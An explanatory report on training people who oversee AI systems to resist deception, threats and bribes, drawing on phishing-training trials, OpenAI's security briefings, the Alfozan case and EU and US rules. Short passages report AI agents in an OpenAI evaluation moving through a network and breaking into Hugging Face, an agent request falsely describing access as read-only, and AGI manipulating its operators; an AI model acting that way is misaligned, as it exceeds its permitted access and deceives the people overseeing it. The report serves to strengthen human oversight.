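# Training human oversight personnel to resist social engineering, coercion and bribery

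## Who oversees AI systems and what pressure they face

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) as the supervision of an AI system by at least one person, who usually has the authority to influence what the system does. An overseer is someone whose job is to approve, monitor, correct or stop an AI system's actions. Companies and legislators rely on overseers as a safeguard, so anyone who wants the system to do something its owner would forbid can target the overseer instead of the software. The pressure may come from an outsider, a colleague or the AI system itself, and it may be a deception, a threat or a payment. *Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, names training as a countermeasure to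 all of these but does not test it.

### Three overseers

An engineer who works with a coding agent, an AI program that edits files and runs commands on her computer, oversees it by granting or refusing permission for certain actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the large agent platforms have converged on this arrangement, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents information about it and continues only after a person has made an explicit, recorded decision. Someone who could steer the engineer's decisions could have the agent read passwords, delete a database or send money.

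People who review AI agents' permission requests often pay little attention even before anyone pressures them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about these requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (some gave more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. They also cite a figure that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of its prompts. A high approval rate does not prove negligence, since most requests may well be harmless. But in an experiment by Yan that Salerno and colleagues describe, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and a human had explicitly approved most of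 the actions in which the agent overreached.

A contractor who reviews flagged outputs works for an outside firm and rules on each of the AI system's answers or decisions that software has selected for review. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool that sets aside applicants the AI has obviously judged fairly and leaves the rest to a person. Ditz and colleagues mention a mental-health chatbot whose overseers watch conversations for signs of danger, such as talk of suicide. An attacker could use this contractor to clear an output that breaks the rules, bury a complaint, or copy private conversations.

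Some managers can halt a deployment. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or a similar procedure. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that the company supplying the system must build this in so that overseers at the organisation using it can halt it safely. An attacker might want the manager to leave a misbehaving system running or restart it too early. The attacker might also want the manager to shut down a working system, which could do as much harm in a hospital or a bank.

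A decision at OpenAI shows how much can depend on such a judgement. On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, which responders traced to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. There is no sign that anyone had pressured the staff, but a person who wanted the evaluation to continue would have needed to influence only the few people on call.

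### Deception, threat and payment

Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The overseer must be able to make a relevant change to the system or its effects (causal power), know enough about the situation (epistemic access), be in charge of their own actions (self-control) and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). These conditions help distinguish the three pressures, because a lie, a threat and a bribe each damage a different condition.

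Social engineering means getting someone to grant access or take an action by deceiving or manipulating them. It works because the target does not know that a rule is at stake. In 2024, a suspected China-based group posed as a ChatGPT user and sent customer support emails to OpenAI's staff (Fiegerman, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, 2024). An employee who fell for it would have thought they were helping a customer.

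Coercion is making someone act by threatening them or people they care about, and it includes blackmail. The target knows that the act is wrong and fears a loss. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) lists employees whose authoritarian home countries pressure them into spying as one of the dangers to AI companies. A threatened person usually still has a choice, though every option is bad, and training for threats makes sense only because that choice remains. Ditz and colleagues describe coercion as an attack on self-control, because an outside force then determines what the overseer does, but this is a little too strong as a general description.

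Bribery means getting someone to breach a duty by offering money or another benefit. The target knows the act is wrong but expects to gain from it, and so no longer intends to do what the role requires. In 2022 a court found a former Twitter employee, Ahmad Abouammo, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information associated with critics of the kingdom in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. The contractor in the example above has access to much the same kind of data, though Abouammo did not oversee an AI system.

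Real approaches often begin as one kind of pressure and turn into another. Suppose that a stranger begins a romance with the manager and asks, over some weeks, about her work. This is social engineering as long as she believes that the affection is genuine and the questions are small talk. If the stranger then threatens to show their messages to her husband unless she keeps a system running, it has become coercion. Mint quotes a security consultant, Randy Watt, who warns that spies may be looking for personal secrets of this kind. The definitions classify what is happening at a given moment, so the same relationship can fall under both. The manager first needs to notice the manipulation, but once she has been threatened she needs somebody she can safely tell. Telling somebody may be harder if she has already revealed things she should not have.

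A consulting fee is harder to classify as social engineering or bribery. An outside firm pays the contractor for an hour's talk about his industry, which may be legal if his employer allows it. The firm pays more for a second call and asks how his team decides which outputs to pass. On the third call, it asks him to pass one. The payment is then plainly a bribe, because he knows it is for a breach of duty. The second call is ambiguous. If he believes the questions are innocent, he is the target of social engineering, but if he suspects the truth and avoids asking, he is close to accepting a bribe. A definition based on what the target knows can't settle that last case, because he has deliberately avoided finding out. For training, the practical answer is a rule that he reports outside payments before the first call, when he has nothing to hide.

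Two more cases are borderline. A blackmailer may claim to hold a recording that does not exist. This is still coercion, because the overseer knows that the requested act is wrong and fears a loss. An engineer whose bonus depends on a launch date may approve too readily although nobody has offered her anything. This is a conflict of interest, and training can do little about it when the employer itself pays people to approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends separating the roles, so that the person who oversees an output does not also benefit from its approval.

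### The same request with a lie, a threat and an offer

For example, the engineer might supervise an agent that matches invoices for a retailer. The agent asks for access to the payment system, including permission to create payments. The company's rules forbid granting this access, but a thief wants the engineer to approve it.

The attacker can deceive the reviewer. He might write to her as the head of finance, claiming that the company has cleared the change and that suppliers will go unpaid unless the agent has access by six o'clock. She approves the request, believing that she is doing her job. The agent's own request could also contain the lie, for example by falsely describing the access as read-only. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* refers to work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks of this type, in which harmless-looking summaries exploit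 a reviewer's trust in automation. Once she recognizes the lie, she has almost nothing to lose by refusing. Training can therefore teach her to recognize such lies, or to follow a habit that protects her even when she suspects nothing. One such habit is call-back, which means checking a request through a channel that she already knows to be the sender's.

An attacker can also threaten an overseer instead of deceiving her. He might send a message that names her son's school and demands her approval by six. She knows immediately that she is being coerced, so training in spotting manipulation doesn't help her. She needs a way to refuse without the threat being carried out. Training can prepare her to report the threat by teaching her whom to call, what that person will do in the next hour, and whether the company will stand by her if the threat concerns something embarrassing. Under two-person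 approval, where an action needs the separate consent of two people, she could not give the attacker what he wants even if she gave in.

Someone trying to influence an engineer who oversees an AI system can also offer her a bribe of, say, 20,000 dollars. As with a threat, she understands the request. But a threatened engineer wants the situation to end and so has a reason to report it, while a tempted engineer has a reason to keep quiet. Training has to make her more willing to refuse, and instruction has the least effect on that. It can teach her what is forbidden, show her how such offers begin and make detection seem likelier, but it cannot easily change what she wants. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) makes a similar point about job design, saying that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests or ill intentions, although satisfying work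 could make good intentions more likely.

In all of these versions, the log has the same entry saying that an authorised engineer approved a request, so the employer cannot tell from it which kind of training would have helped.

The example also shows why recognition, which is noticing that a manipulation is under way, is separate from resistance, which is not doing what the manipulator wants. A theory of persuasion from the 1990s holds that people who recognise an attempt to persuade them will resist it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) draws on this theory for a warning to people who are about to talk with a persuasive chatbot. But the engineer who faces a threat or an offer knows what is happening and may still comply, and the engineer with a firm call-back habit may resist a lie that she never notices. The same gap appears in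 experiments with chatbots. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), a warning made participants less likely to comply with the manipulation, although most of them flagged nothing.

### How researchers judge training

A training programme can change what people know, what they intend and what they do, and success at one of these is poor evidence of success at another. A quiz measures knowledge, such as whether an engineer can pick the fake message out of a set of five. Intention is what she says she would do, as when 56.1% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents say that they would never grant an agent root access, meaning full control of the machine. Behaviour is what she does when the request arrives unannounced during ordinary work. Employers usually test behaviour with simulated phishing, in which they send deceptive emails to their own staff and measure the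 failure rate, the share of people tested who do what an attacker would want.

Quizzes are inexpensive but nearly worthless for measuring resistance to bribery, because a person who intends to take the money knows the right answer as well as anyone. They can mislead even for deception. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reviews earlier studies in which scores rose after training but returned to their old level within four to five months. *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* (Jayatilaka and Beu, 2021) points to a gap between delivering such programmes and measuring them. For manipulation by AI, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) proposes that evaluations distinguish recognition, trust, changes in belief or behaviour, and resistance. Evaluations of overseers could also measure reporting, because an engineer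 who refuses a thief but tells nobody leaves the thief free to try a colleague.

A behavioural test also needs a control group that takes the same test without the training. Ho and colleagues sent ten different fake emails to the staff of a large hospital system in California. About 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, and 30.8% clicked on one about the vacation policy. An employer who sent the vacation email in January, trained everyone and sent the password email in February would see far fewer clicks even if nobody had learned anything. The researchers therefore left a randomly chosen fifth of the staff untrained and compared the groups on the same emails.

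Older studies often lack a comparison group. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists a 2013 study by Jansson and von Solms in which 976 users reacted insecurely to a fake attack in one week and did not in the next. The training may have worked, but some of those users would probably have behaved better the second time anyway, and we can't tell how many from that number alone. In a 2017 experiment on the same list, Jensen and colleagues assigned people to mindfulness training, rules training or no training, and ten days later sent a simulated email asking for their university credentials. The mindfulness group did better than both other groups, and this comparison is much stronger evidence.

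How large a training effect looks depends on whether it is stated as an absolute or a relative reduction. If 10% of untrained staff approve a false request and 8% of trained staff do, the absolute reduction is 2 percentage points, or 20 fewer failures per 1,000 people, and the relative reduction is 20%. Both figures are correct, but a company that sells training will naturally advertise the 20%. In the hospital trial, 3.44% of the control group fell for a fake email about a login account, compared with 1.14% of one trained group. That is an absolute reduction of 2.3 percentage points and a relative reduction of two thirds.

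The absolute failure rate usually matters more for overseers, because an attacker may need to fool only one of them. An attacker might make the same false request to 20 engineers, any of whom can approve it alone. If each engineer independently has a 10% chance of approving it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. If training lowers each engineer's chance to 8%, the overall chance is still about 81%.

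Almost none of the people in these studies oversee AI. The evidence comes mostly from hospital staff, university employees, soldiers, police officers and volunteers recruited online. How well it applies to AI overseers depends on the type of pressure. A fake email works on a nurse much as it works on an engineer, although clicking on links is incidental to the nurse's job, while approving requests is a routine part of the engineer's. The evidence on threats and bribes is harder to apply, because experimenters cannot ethically threaten a subject's child and a volunteer who turns down play money gives up very little.

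## What AI companies and the law now require of staff training

AI companies brief their employees on spies, but these briefings are mostly about protecting secrets. European law requires training for some overseers, but the rules do not mention anyone trying to deceive, threaten or bribe them. US rules for contractors who handle classified information do mention these pressures, though they too were written to protect secrets.

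### The briefings at OpenAI

In one OpenAI training scenario, a spy befriends an employee who has brought their child to a San Francisco playground. The spy regularly turns up with a child too, and asks about the employee's work during small talk. A Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, which Mint republished, describes this scenario and other parts of the briefings. Company leaders have also warned that outsiders might offer employees money, listen to them in cafes or try to seduce them.

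OpenAI also tells employees a story about a US diplomat in Russia. Spies tried to seduce him by sending a blond woman to his hotel room with champagne. When he turned her away, they sent a red-haired woman, and finally a young man. A refusal may only lead the other side to try something else, so an employee has good reason to report even a failed first approach.

Employees can follow other instructions without recognising a spy. They should avoid wearing OpenAI's logo outside the office, use screen protectors on public transport and wipe whiteboards after use, in case someone has compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff. The rule about screens addresses an alleged spying method. WFTV's *Russian national accused of spying on employees of Silicon Valley* reports that, according to US prosecutors, a Russian man's handlers sent him to a coffee shop near a defence and technology company to photograph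 employees' laptop screens. Police learned of him after an employee reported that a driver had followed them for nearly 30 miles.

These briefings would only partly help an overseer. The playground stranger wants information, and an engineer who has learned not to talk about her work could still approve a false request that looks like part of it. Hiding the logo makes her harder to identify, which helps against any kind of approach. But the Journal describes no practice in refusing an approval and no instructions for someone who has already been threatened.

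Almost everything known about the briefings comes from unnamed people familiar with them. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Journal only that the company has a security team with experience in physical security, insider risk and information security. The Journal reports that employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings, but gives no details. None of the three companies has published a test of whether its briefings change what employees do.

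### The Alfozan case

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recording device behind a television in an executive conference room, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on October 9. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, and he has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

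The evidence in the complaint is circumstantial. Company cameras recorded Alfozan near the room, which he had no authority to enter, but the room had no camera when someone installed the device. The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder* quotes further allegations from an FBI press release. Someone used a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife to submit prompts about building and hiding a recorder. On October 5, Alfozan entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. OpenAI's staff found a similar device in his bag at about the same time.

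His lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that the charge concerns only a recording statute. He also asked people not to draw conclusions from his client's nationality. OpenAI said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights (the numerical values that determine how a model behaves), source code or customer data.

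Prosecutors have suggested a foreign connection but have not charged one. In an October filing, they cited Alfozan's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI project, The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports. They left open whether Alfozan wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both. The complaint does not establish that the Saudi government directed or took part in the alleged conduct, according to IANS's *OpenAI engineer held in US over secret recorder*. By contrast, prosecutors charged the former Twitter employee Ahmad Abouammo and his co-defendants as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia from the start, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* announced.

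By late November the espionage theory looked weaker and the recording allegation stronger. Prosecutors acknowledged that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, taken trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At a hearing on November 24, Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." At the same hearing, a prosecutor said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI, and trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer may have such material for legitimate reasons, so having it does not by itself show theft. His trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

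Whatever the verdict, the arrest does not show whether OpenAI's briefings work. The briefings teach employees to resist people who try to deceive, threaten or pay them, and prosecutors do not allege that anyone did so to Alfozan. If he planted the device on his own initiative, a warning about strangers at playgrounds would have been irrelevant.

We would learn little from a single arrest about whether the briefings work, even if an outsider had recruited the employee. Suppose spies approach 50 employees, and ten would agree without training but only five with it. The briefings would have halved the number of recruits, but the public might see one arrest in either case, because arrests also depend on how many recruits the company catches. Better detection could even produce more arrests while fewer employees gave in. Randy Watt, the security consultant who warned about blackmail, told the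 Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but he offered no data for that ratio. To judge the briefings, OpenAI would need to compare briefed and unbriefed employees in the same unannounced test.

### How much one employee can reach

A briefing can lower the chance that an employee gives in, but the damage if he does depends on what he can access. Former OpenAI employees told Reuters that the recording device did not surprise them, The Indian Express reported. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. The company kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly checked the security of internal tools such as sandboxes,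 the closed-off environments where researchers stress-test models.

OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the shared repository does not contain model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company's recent actions "show that program doing its job". One of Reuters' sources said an executive moved a quarter of the production engineers to work on security infrastructure in August.

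The complaints and OpenAI's answer could both be accurate, because the complaints are mostly about past practice and the answer is mostly about the present. But at least some of the exposure seems to have lasted until this summer. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers broke into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI said it had since taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

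Limiting overseers' permissions also reduces what a thief can gain by bribing them. An engineer who can only grant an agent read-only access to one database is much less useful to a thief than one who can approve anything the agent requests. A company can narrow these permissions in an afternoon, even if it doesn't yet know whether its training works.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets out its most direct rule on training overseers in Article 26. An organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. High-risk systems include those for hiring, so the rule would cover the contractor who reviews a hiring tool's decisions if the organisation relies on him for oversight. It usually would not cover the engineer who supervises an ordinary coding agent.

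Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. This two-person approval is meant to prevent mistaken identifications, but it would also force a briber to corrupt two people.

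Neither article mentions third parties threatening, bribing or manipulating the overseer. Elsewhere in the Act, Article 5 bans certain AI systems that use manipulative techniques to cause significant harm, and Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit their technical weaknesses. But a thief who phones the overseer and pretends to be her manager exploits no weakness in the software. An employer could reasonably read "necessary competence" to include handling such a call, but the text does not require this reading.

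The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, also postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 4 applies more widely because it is not limited to high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, it required organisations that supply or use AI to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and understand its risks. In its November 2025 Omnibus proposal, the European Commission sought to replace this duty with a requirement that the Commission and member states encourage such measures. Employers should therefore check the amended article before relying on the 2024 wording. Neither the 2024 text nor the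 Commission's proposal mentions people who put pressure on staff.

### Rules for cleared contractors in the United States

US companies whose employees have security clearances must follow the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, a federal regulation. It requires insider-threat training before an employee gets access to classified information and every year afterwards. The training must cover how adversaries recruit insiders, what behaviour may indicate an insider threat and how to report it.

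Cleared employees also have personal reporting duties under Security Executive Agent Directive 3, which took effect in 2017. They must report contact with known or suspected foreign intelligence services, and continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection, personal obligation or the exchange of personal information. They must also report attempts to obtain classified information through elicitation (drawing it out in conversation), exploitation, blackmail, coercion or enticement. People with the highest levels of access must report unusual gains of $10,000 or more.

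The duty to report relationships has an advantage over training employees to spot spies, because an employee does not have to decide whether a new friend is one. If the playground stranger were a foreign national, a cleared employee would have to report the friendship once it became close enough, even if she thought it innocent. Someone with more information could then look into it.

AI companies could not copy these rules unchanged. The rules protect classified information, so they might not cover a threat intended to make an engineer approve a payment. A company would have to extend them to cover attempts to obtain an approval, a shutdown or a restart. Clearances are also generally limited to US citizens, while the large AI companies employ many foreign nationals. If these employees had to report close foreign contacts, they would be reporting much of their family life. A narrower rule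 would suit AI companies better, requiring employees to report anyone, of any nationality, who asks about their oversight work without a clear reason or offers them a benefit connected with it.

Such a rule also depends on employees believing that they will not be severely punished for reporting. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers who it said had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested by FBI for planting covert recording device* (Singh, 2026) reports that the three published a letter arguing that the abrupt firings could undermine a culture in which researchers raise safety concerns. A company must be able to punish breaches, but an overseer who has already told a stranger too much may not report it if she expects to lose her job.

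The US government requires this training, but that does not show that it works. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, describes personnel security as a relatively underdeveloped field in which many practices have little solid evidence behind them. The US rules are a useful list of what to cover, but employers cannot use them to judge how much protection to expect.

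### A proposal for psychological training

A proposal on an internet forum would go further than any of these rules. It addresses the danger that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual work, might manipulate its operators. To build a "basic immunity" to manipulation, everyone who interacts with AGI would have to train in resisting stress, thinking critically, staying calm under flattery and emotional attacks, and protecting personal information.

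The training would come with strict working conditions. Operators would talk to the system in sessions of at most 30 minutes, for no more than two hours a day, and take psychological tests before and after each session. They would change posts every two or three months. They would work in pairs on the same question but record their findings separately, and a serious disagreement would trigger another check. Software would also remove emotional appeals and false urgency from the system's messages.

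The proposal offers no evidence for any of this. It cites no trial of the training and gives no reason for choosing 30 minutes, and its author concedes that complete safety is impossible. The limits would also be expensive. Covering a full day in two-hour shifts with two people on each would take 24 operators, not counting cover for illness and days off. Moving operators every few months would give an attacker less time to cultivate any one of them, but it would also remove people just as they were learning how the system normally behaves.

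Working in pairs is the most promising part because it could help even if the psychological training failed. If the system persuaded one operator, the other's separate findings might still expose the problem. Pairs would offer less protection if the same argument could persuade both operators. An employer could test this by giving both members of a pair the same misleading advice and counting how often at least one rejects it.

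## Phishing training in two large workforces

Most of the good evidence on training people to resist deception comes from simulated phishing, because researchers can count clicks among thousands of people busy with other work. Two of the largest datasets cover 19,789 employees of the Californian hospital system mentioned earlier and 19,341 employees of a research university. Training lowered the share of hospital employees who clicked by less than two percentage points. University employees who had just clicked and seen a lesson were somewhat more likely to click the next time. Neither study looked separately at people who oversee AI.

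### The trial at UC San Diego Health

Ho and colleagues analysed eight months of simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health between January and October 2023. The staff included doctors, nurses and people in finance, human resources and IT. Each received one fake email a month and failed the test if they clicked the link in it.

The hospital system randomly assigned the employees to five groups of nearly 4,000. Control group members who clicked saw an ordinary error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw embedded training, which is instruction shown immediately after a click. Two groups got a static web page of tips, and two got an interactive exercise that asked them to look for warning signs in an email. In each pair, one group got generic material and the other got material that used the email that had just fooled the employee. Subsets of each group received the emails in different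 orders, so that an easy email late in the year would not look like progress.

The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did, as the gap between 1.8% for the Outlook email and 30.8% for the vacation email suggests. Rates differed widely even between emails on similar subjects. Only 7.6% clicked on a message about enrolling for benefits, far fewer than clicked on the vacation email. The table compares the control group with the trained groups on each email.

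| Subject of the email | Control group | Trained groups, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.62% | 1.52% to 2.41% |
| Stolen login password | 3.44% | 0.97% to 1.27% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.02% | 6.67% to 7.01% |
| Shared Microsoft document | 9.56% | 6.38% to 7.45% |
| Medical document | 9.89% | 8.54% to 9.37% |
| Docusign document | 11.06% | 9.75% to 10.20% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.67% | 8.25% to 9.32% |
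| Speeding ticket | 20.39% | 16.37% to 20.07% |
| Dress code | 29.96% | 26.88% to 27.41% |
| Vacation policy | 31.02% | 29.85% to 31.99% |

On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. In a statistical model that adjusted for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, the odds of failing were 9.5% lower with training. The difference is small but, with so many employees, unlikely to be due to chance. No kind of training did best on every email. Some of the variation in the table is noise. Only about 1,000 people in each group received the Outlook email, so the gap between 1.62% and 2.41% is about eight clicks.

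Over the eight months, 56% of the employees failed at least once, although only 9.7% failed in the first month. About a quarter failed at least twice, and one person clicked on all eight emails. Hundreds of people avoided the first seven and then fell for the eighth, so a person who passes one test may just not have received an email that would fool them.

The control group also took the hospital system's annual security course, and seeing an error page after a strange email may have made some of its members suspicious. The trial therefore measures the added effect of embedded training, which could be a little less than its effect on people with no training.

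### Why the lessons taught so little

Embedded training reaches only people who click. In a typical month about 10% of the staff failed, so the other 90% received no training, including many who would fail later. The 56% figure shows that people who avoid one email can still need help with the next, though employers who use this method assume otherwise.

When employees did reach a lesson, more than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds. Between 37% and 51% of sessions, depending on the kind of training, had a recorded length of zero, though script-blocking software may have caused some of these zeros. Employees finished 24% of the lessons. If a tenth of the staff click in a month and a quarter of those finish the lesson, about one employee in 40 has completed it that month.

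Employees finished 23% of the lessons they saw for the first time and 24% of later ones, so boredom from repeated testing does not explain the low completion rate. Ho and colleagues think it more likely that people treat security as secondary to whatever they opened their email to do. Volunteers in laboratory studies come specifically to take part and may spend 15 minutes on the material, which helps explain why those studies found larger benefits.

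If an employer tested 20 AI overseers in this way and 10% approved a fake request, only two people would see the lesson, and at the hospital system's completion rate there is a good chance that neither would finish it. With a group this small, the employer could easily discuss the fake request with all 20 afterwards, including those who refused it.

### The annual course and the finished lessons

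Two further results from the hospital system are easy to overinterpret. The first concerns the general online awareness course that every employee had to take once a year. Employees who had finished it within the past month failed about as often as those who had finished it nearly a year before. In the statistical model, each additional 30 days since the course lowered the odds of failing by only 0.2%.

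This comparison was not randomised. When people took the course depended mainly on when they had joined, and in an average month about 16% of the staff were overdue. People who put off a compulsory course may differ from their colleagues in other ways. More importantly, nobody was exempt, so the researchers could compare recent training only with older training. Failure rates would be equal if the course taught nothing useful, but also if it taught something that lasted for more than a year. Ho and colleagues favour the first explanation because people's scores on security quizzes usually fall back within months. That is reasonable, but an employer cannot tell from this result what would happen if it dropped the course.

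The other result is more encouraging. Among employees assigned to interactive exercises, those who had finished at least one had 19% lower odds of failing later tests than those who had seen an exercise but not finished it. But employees chose whether to finish. Conscientious people may be more likely both to complete an exercise and to look carefully at an email, so the exercises may not have caused the difference.

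Ho and colleagues respond that conscientiousness alone cannot explain why people who finished interactive exercises did better, because people who finished static pages did not. The argument has some force, but finishing a static page only meant clicking a button at the bottom, while finishing an interactive exercise meant answering every question, so the harder task may have selected more careful people. Employees finished about 33% of the generic static lessons and 16% of the generic interactive ones, which is consistent with this.

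The same doubt applies to the finding that each additional static lesson an employee completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing again. Only someone who keeps clicking can complete several embedded lessons, so these employees were probably more vulnerable from the start. The researchers suspect that the static pages may also have done harm, because they saw no such increase with the interactive exercises. An employer could settle either question only by choosing at random who must complete a lesson.

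### How one click affects the next

The university's records cover a longer period. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* analyses 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a large research university sent to its faculty and staff between June 2016 and February 2020. Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. Everyone who clicked was taken to a lesson, but these figures do not show that the lessons caused the higher rate.

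Some people click on most phishing emails and others on almost none. Those who click on most will probably click again next month whatever they are taught. Comparing people who have just clicked with people who have not therefore largely measures a difference that was already there. To find out what the click and the lesson did, the researchers had to remove that difference.

They did this in two ways. First, they estimated each person's lasting tendency to click from facts such as whether she had clicked on the first email, how many emails she had received, and her department and job status, and then compared people who were alike in these respects. Second, they adjusted for each person's recent history, which affects the next click and is itself partly a result of earlier lessons. They used this history to calculate how likely each click had been, and gave more weight to people who did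 something unexpected, such as a frequent clicker who did not click this time. After this weighting, those who clicked and those who did not had similar histories.

Without either correction, a click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 11.6 percentage points. Correcting for recent history reduced this to 9.8 points, correcting for lasting tendency reduced it to 1.4, and correcting for both gave 7.1. The researchers treat 1.4 and 7.1 as the ends of a plausible range. They regard 7.1 as the upper end because facts such as a person's department capture lasting tendency only imperfectly, so the estimate probably still includes some of it.

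At the low end of the range, 1.4 points, nearly 90% of the original difference comes from who the employees are, but at the high end, 7.1 points, only about 40% does. The researchers conclude that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people, but this depends on the true figure being well below the high end.

Everyone at the university who clicked was sent to a lesson, so neither figure separates the effect of the lesson from that of the click. Clicking also made people 0.8 points more likely to report the next fake email. The researchers suggest that a friendly page with no penalty may teach people that clicking is safe. As evidence, they point out that a click had a larger effect on people who spent at least 20 seconds on the page (8.0 points) than on those who left within 10 seconds (6.9 points). But as at the hospital system, those who stayed may have differed from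 those who left.

#### Similar emails and transfer

Transfer means that training on one trick also protects a person against tricks she has not trained on. The university data can help show whether this happens because the researchers recorded which of five persuasive cues each email used: authority, urgency, money, curiosity or a reference to internal business. They measured the similarity of two successive emails by dividing the number of cues the emails shared by the number of different cues that appeared in either. For example, an email that used authority and urgency and one that used authority and curiosity would share one cue out of three, giving a similarity of one third.

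A click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 4.1 points when the two emails shared no cues, and by 11.1 points when their cues were identical. The increase in reporting also disappeared when the emails were very similar. The opposite pattern would be expected if the lesson had taught people to recognise a particular trick. One explanation is that people have specific weaknesses. Someone who reacts quickly to urgent messages will tend to do so again, and correcting for their general tendency to click would not fully remove this effect.

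This suggests testing each overseer on several kinds of false request. An engineer who recognizes a fake urgent deadline may still approve a request that looks like routine internal work. The hospital results suggest the same, since some of the most effective emails were dull messages about office policy.

#### Pages that seemed to remove the effect

Repeat clicking was much less common after some of the university's lessons. When the lesson page had none of the features that the researchers recorded, a click raised the chance of clicking again by 6.2 percentage points. The increase was 1.3 points if the page explained how the email had exploited the reader's emotions or mental shortcuts, and 0.1 points, effectively zero, if it also urged the reader to report suspicious messages. Pages that marked up the suspicious parts of the email, a common design, seemed to increase repeat clicking slightly.

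Emails that appeared to concern internal business had the largest effect, 13.0 points, when the lesson did not discuss emotions or shortcuts. When the lesson did discuss them, the effect was 2.6 points. This matters for overseers because an attacker who wants an approval will often pose as a colleague.

These designs are promising but unproven. The university paired each page with one email instead of assigning pages to people at random, and every page that discussed emotions or shortcuts followed an email that appealed to curiosity. Such emails tended to produce less repeat clicking anyway, so the researchers could not fully separate the page's effect from the email's. An employer could separate the two fairly cheaply by sending everyone the same email and choosing at random which page each person sees.

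### Two trials from ETH Zurich

At a large company in logistics, finance, transport and IT, embedded training seemed to make employees more likely to fall for phishing. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 randomly chosen employees for 15 months, during which each received eight fake phishing emails. Only half were sent to a training page if they fell for one. The trained half clicked on roughly 6.1% of the emails (3,593 clicks), compared with 5.2% (3,087 clicks) for the untrained half. The trained employees were also more likely to enter a password or enable a dangerous attachment.

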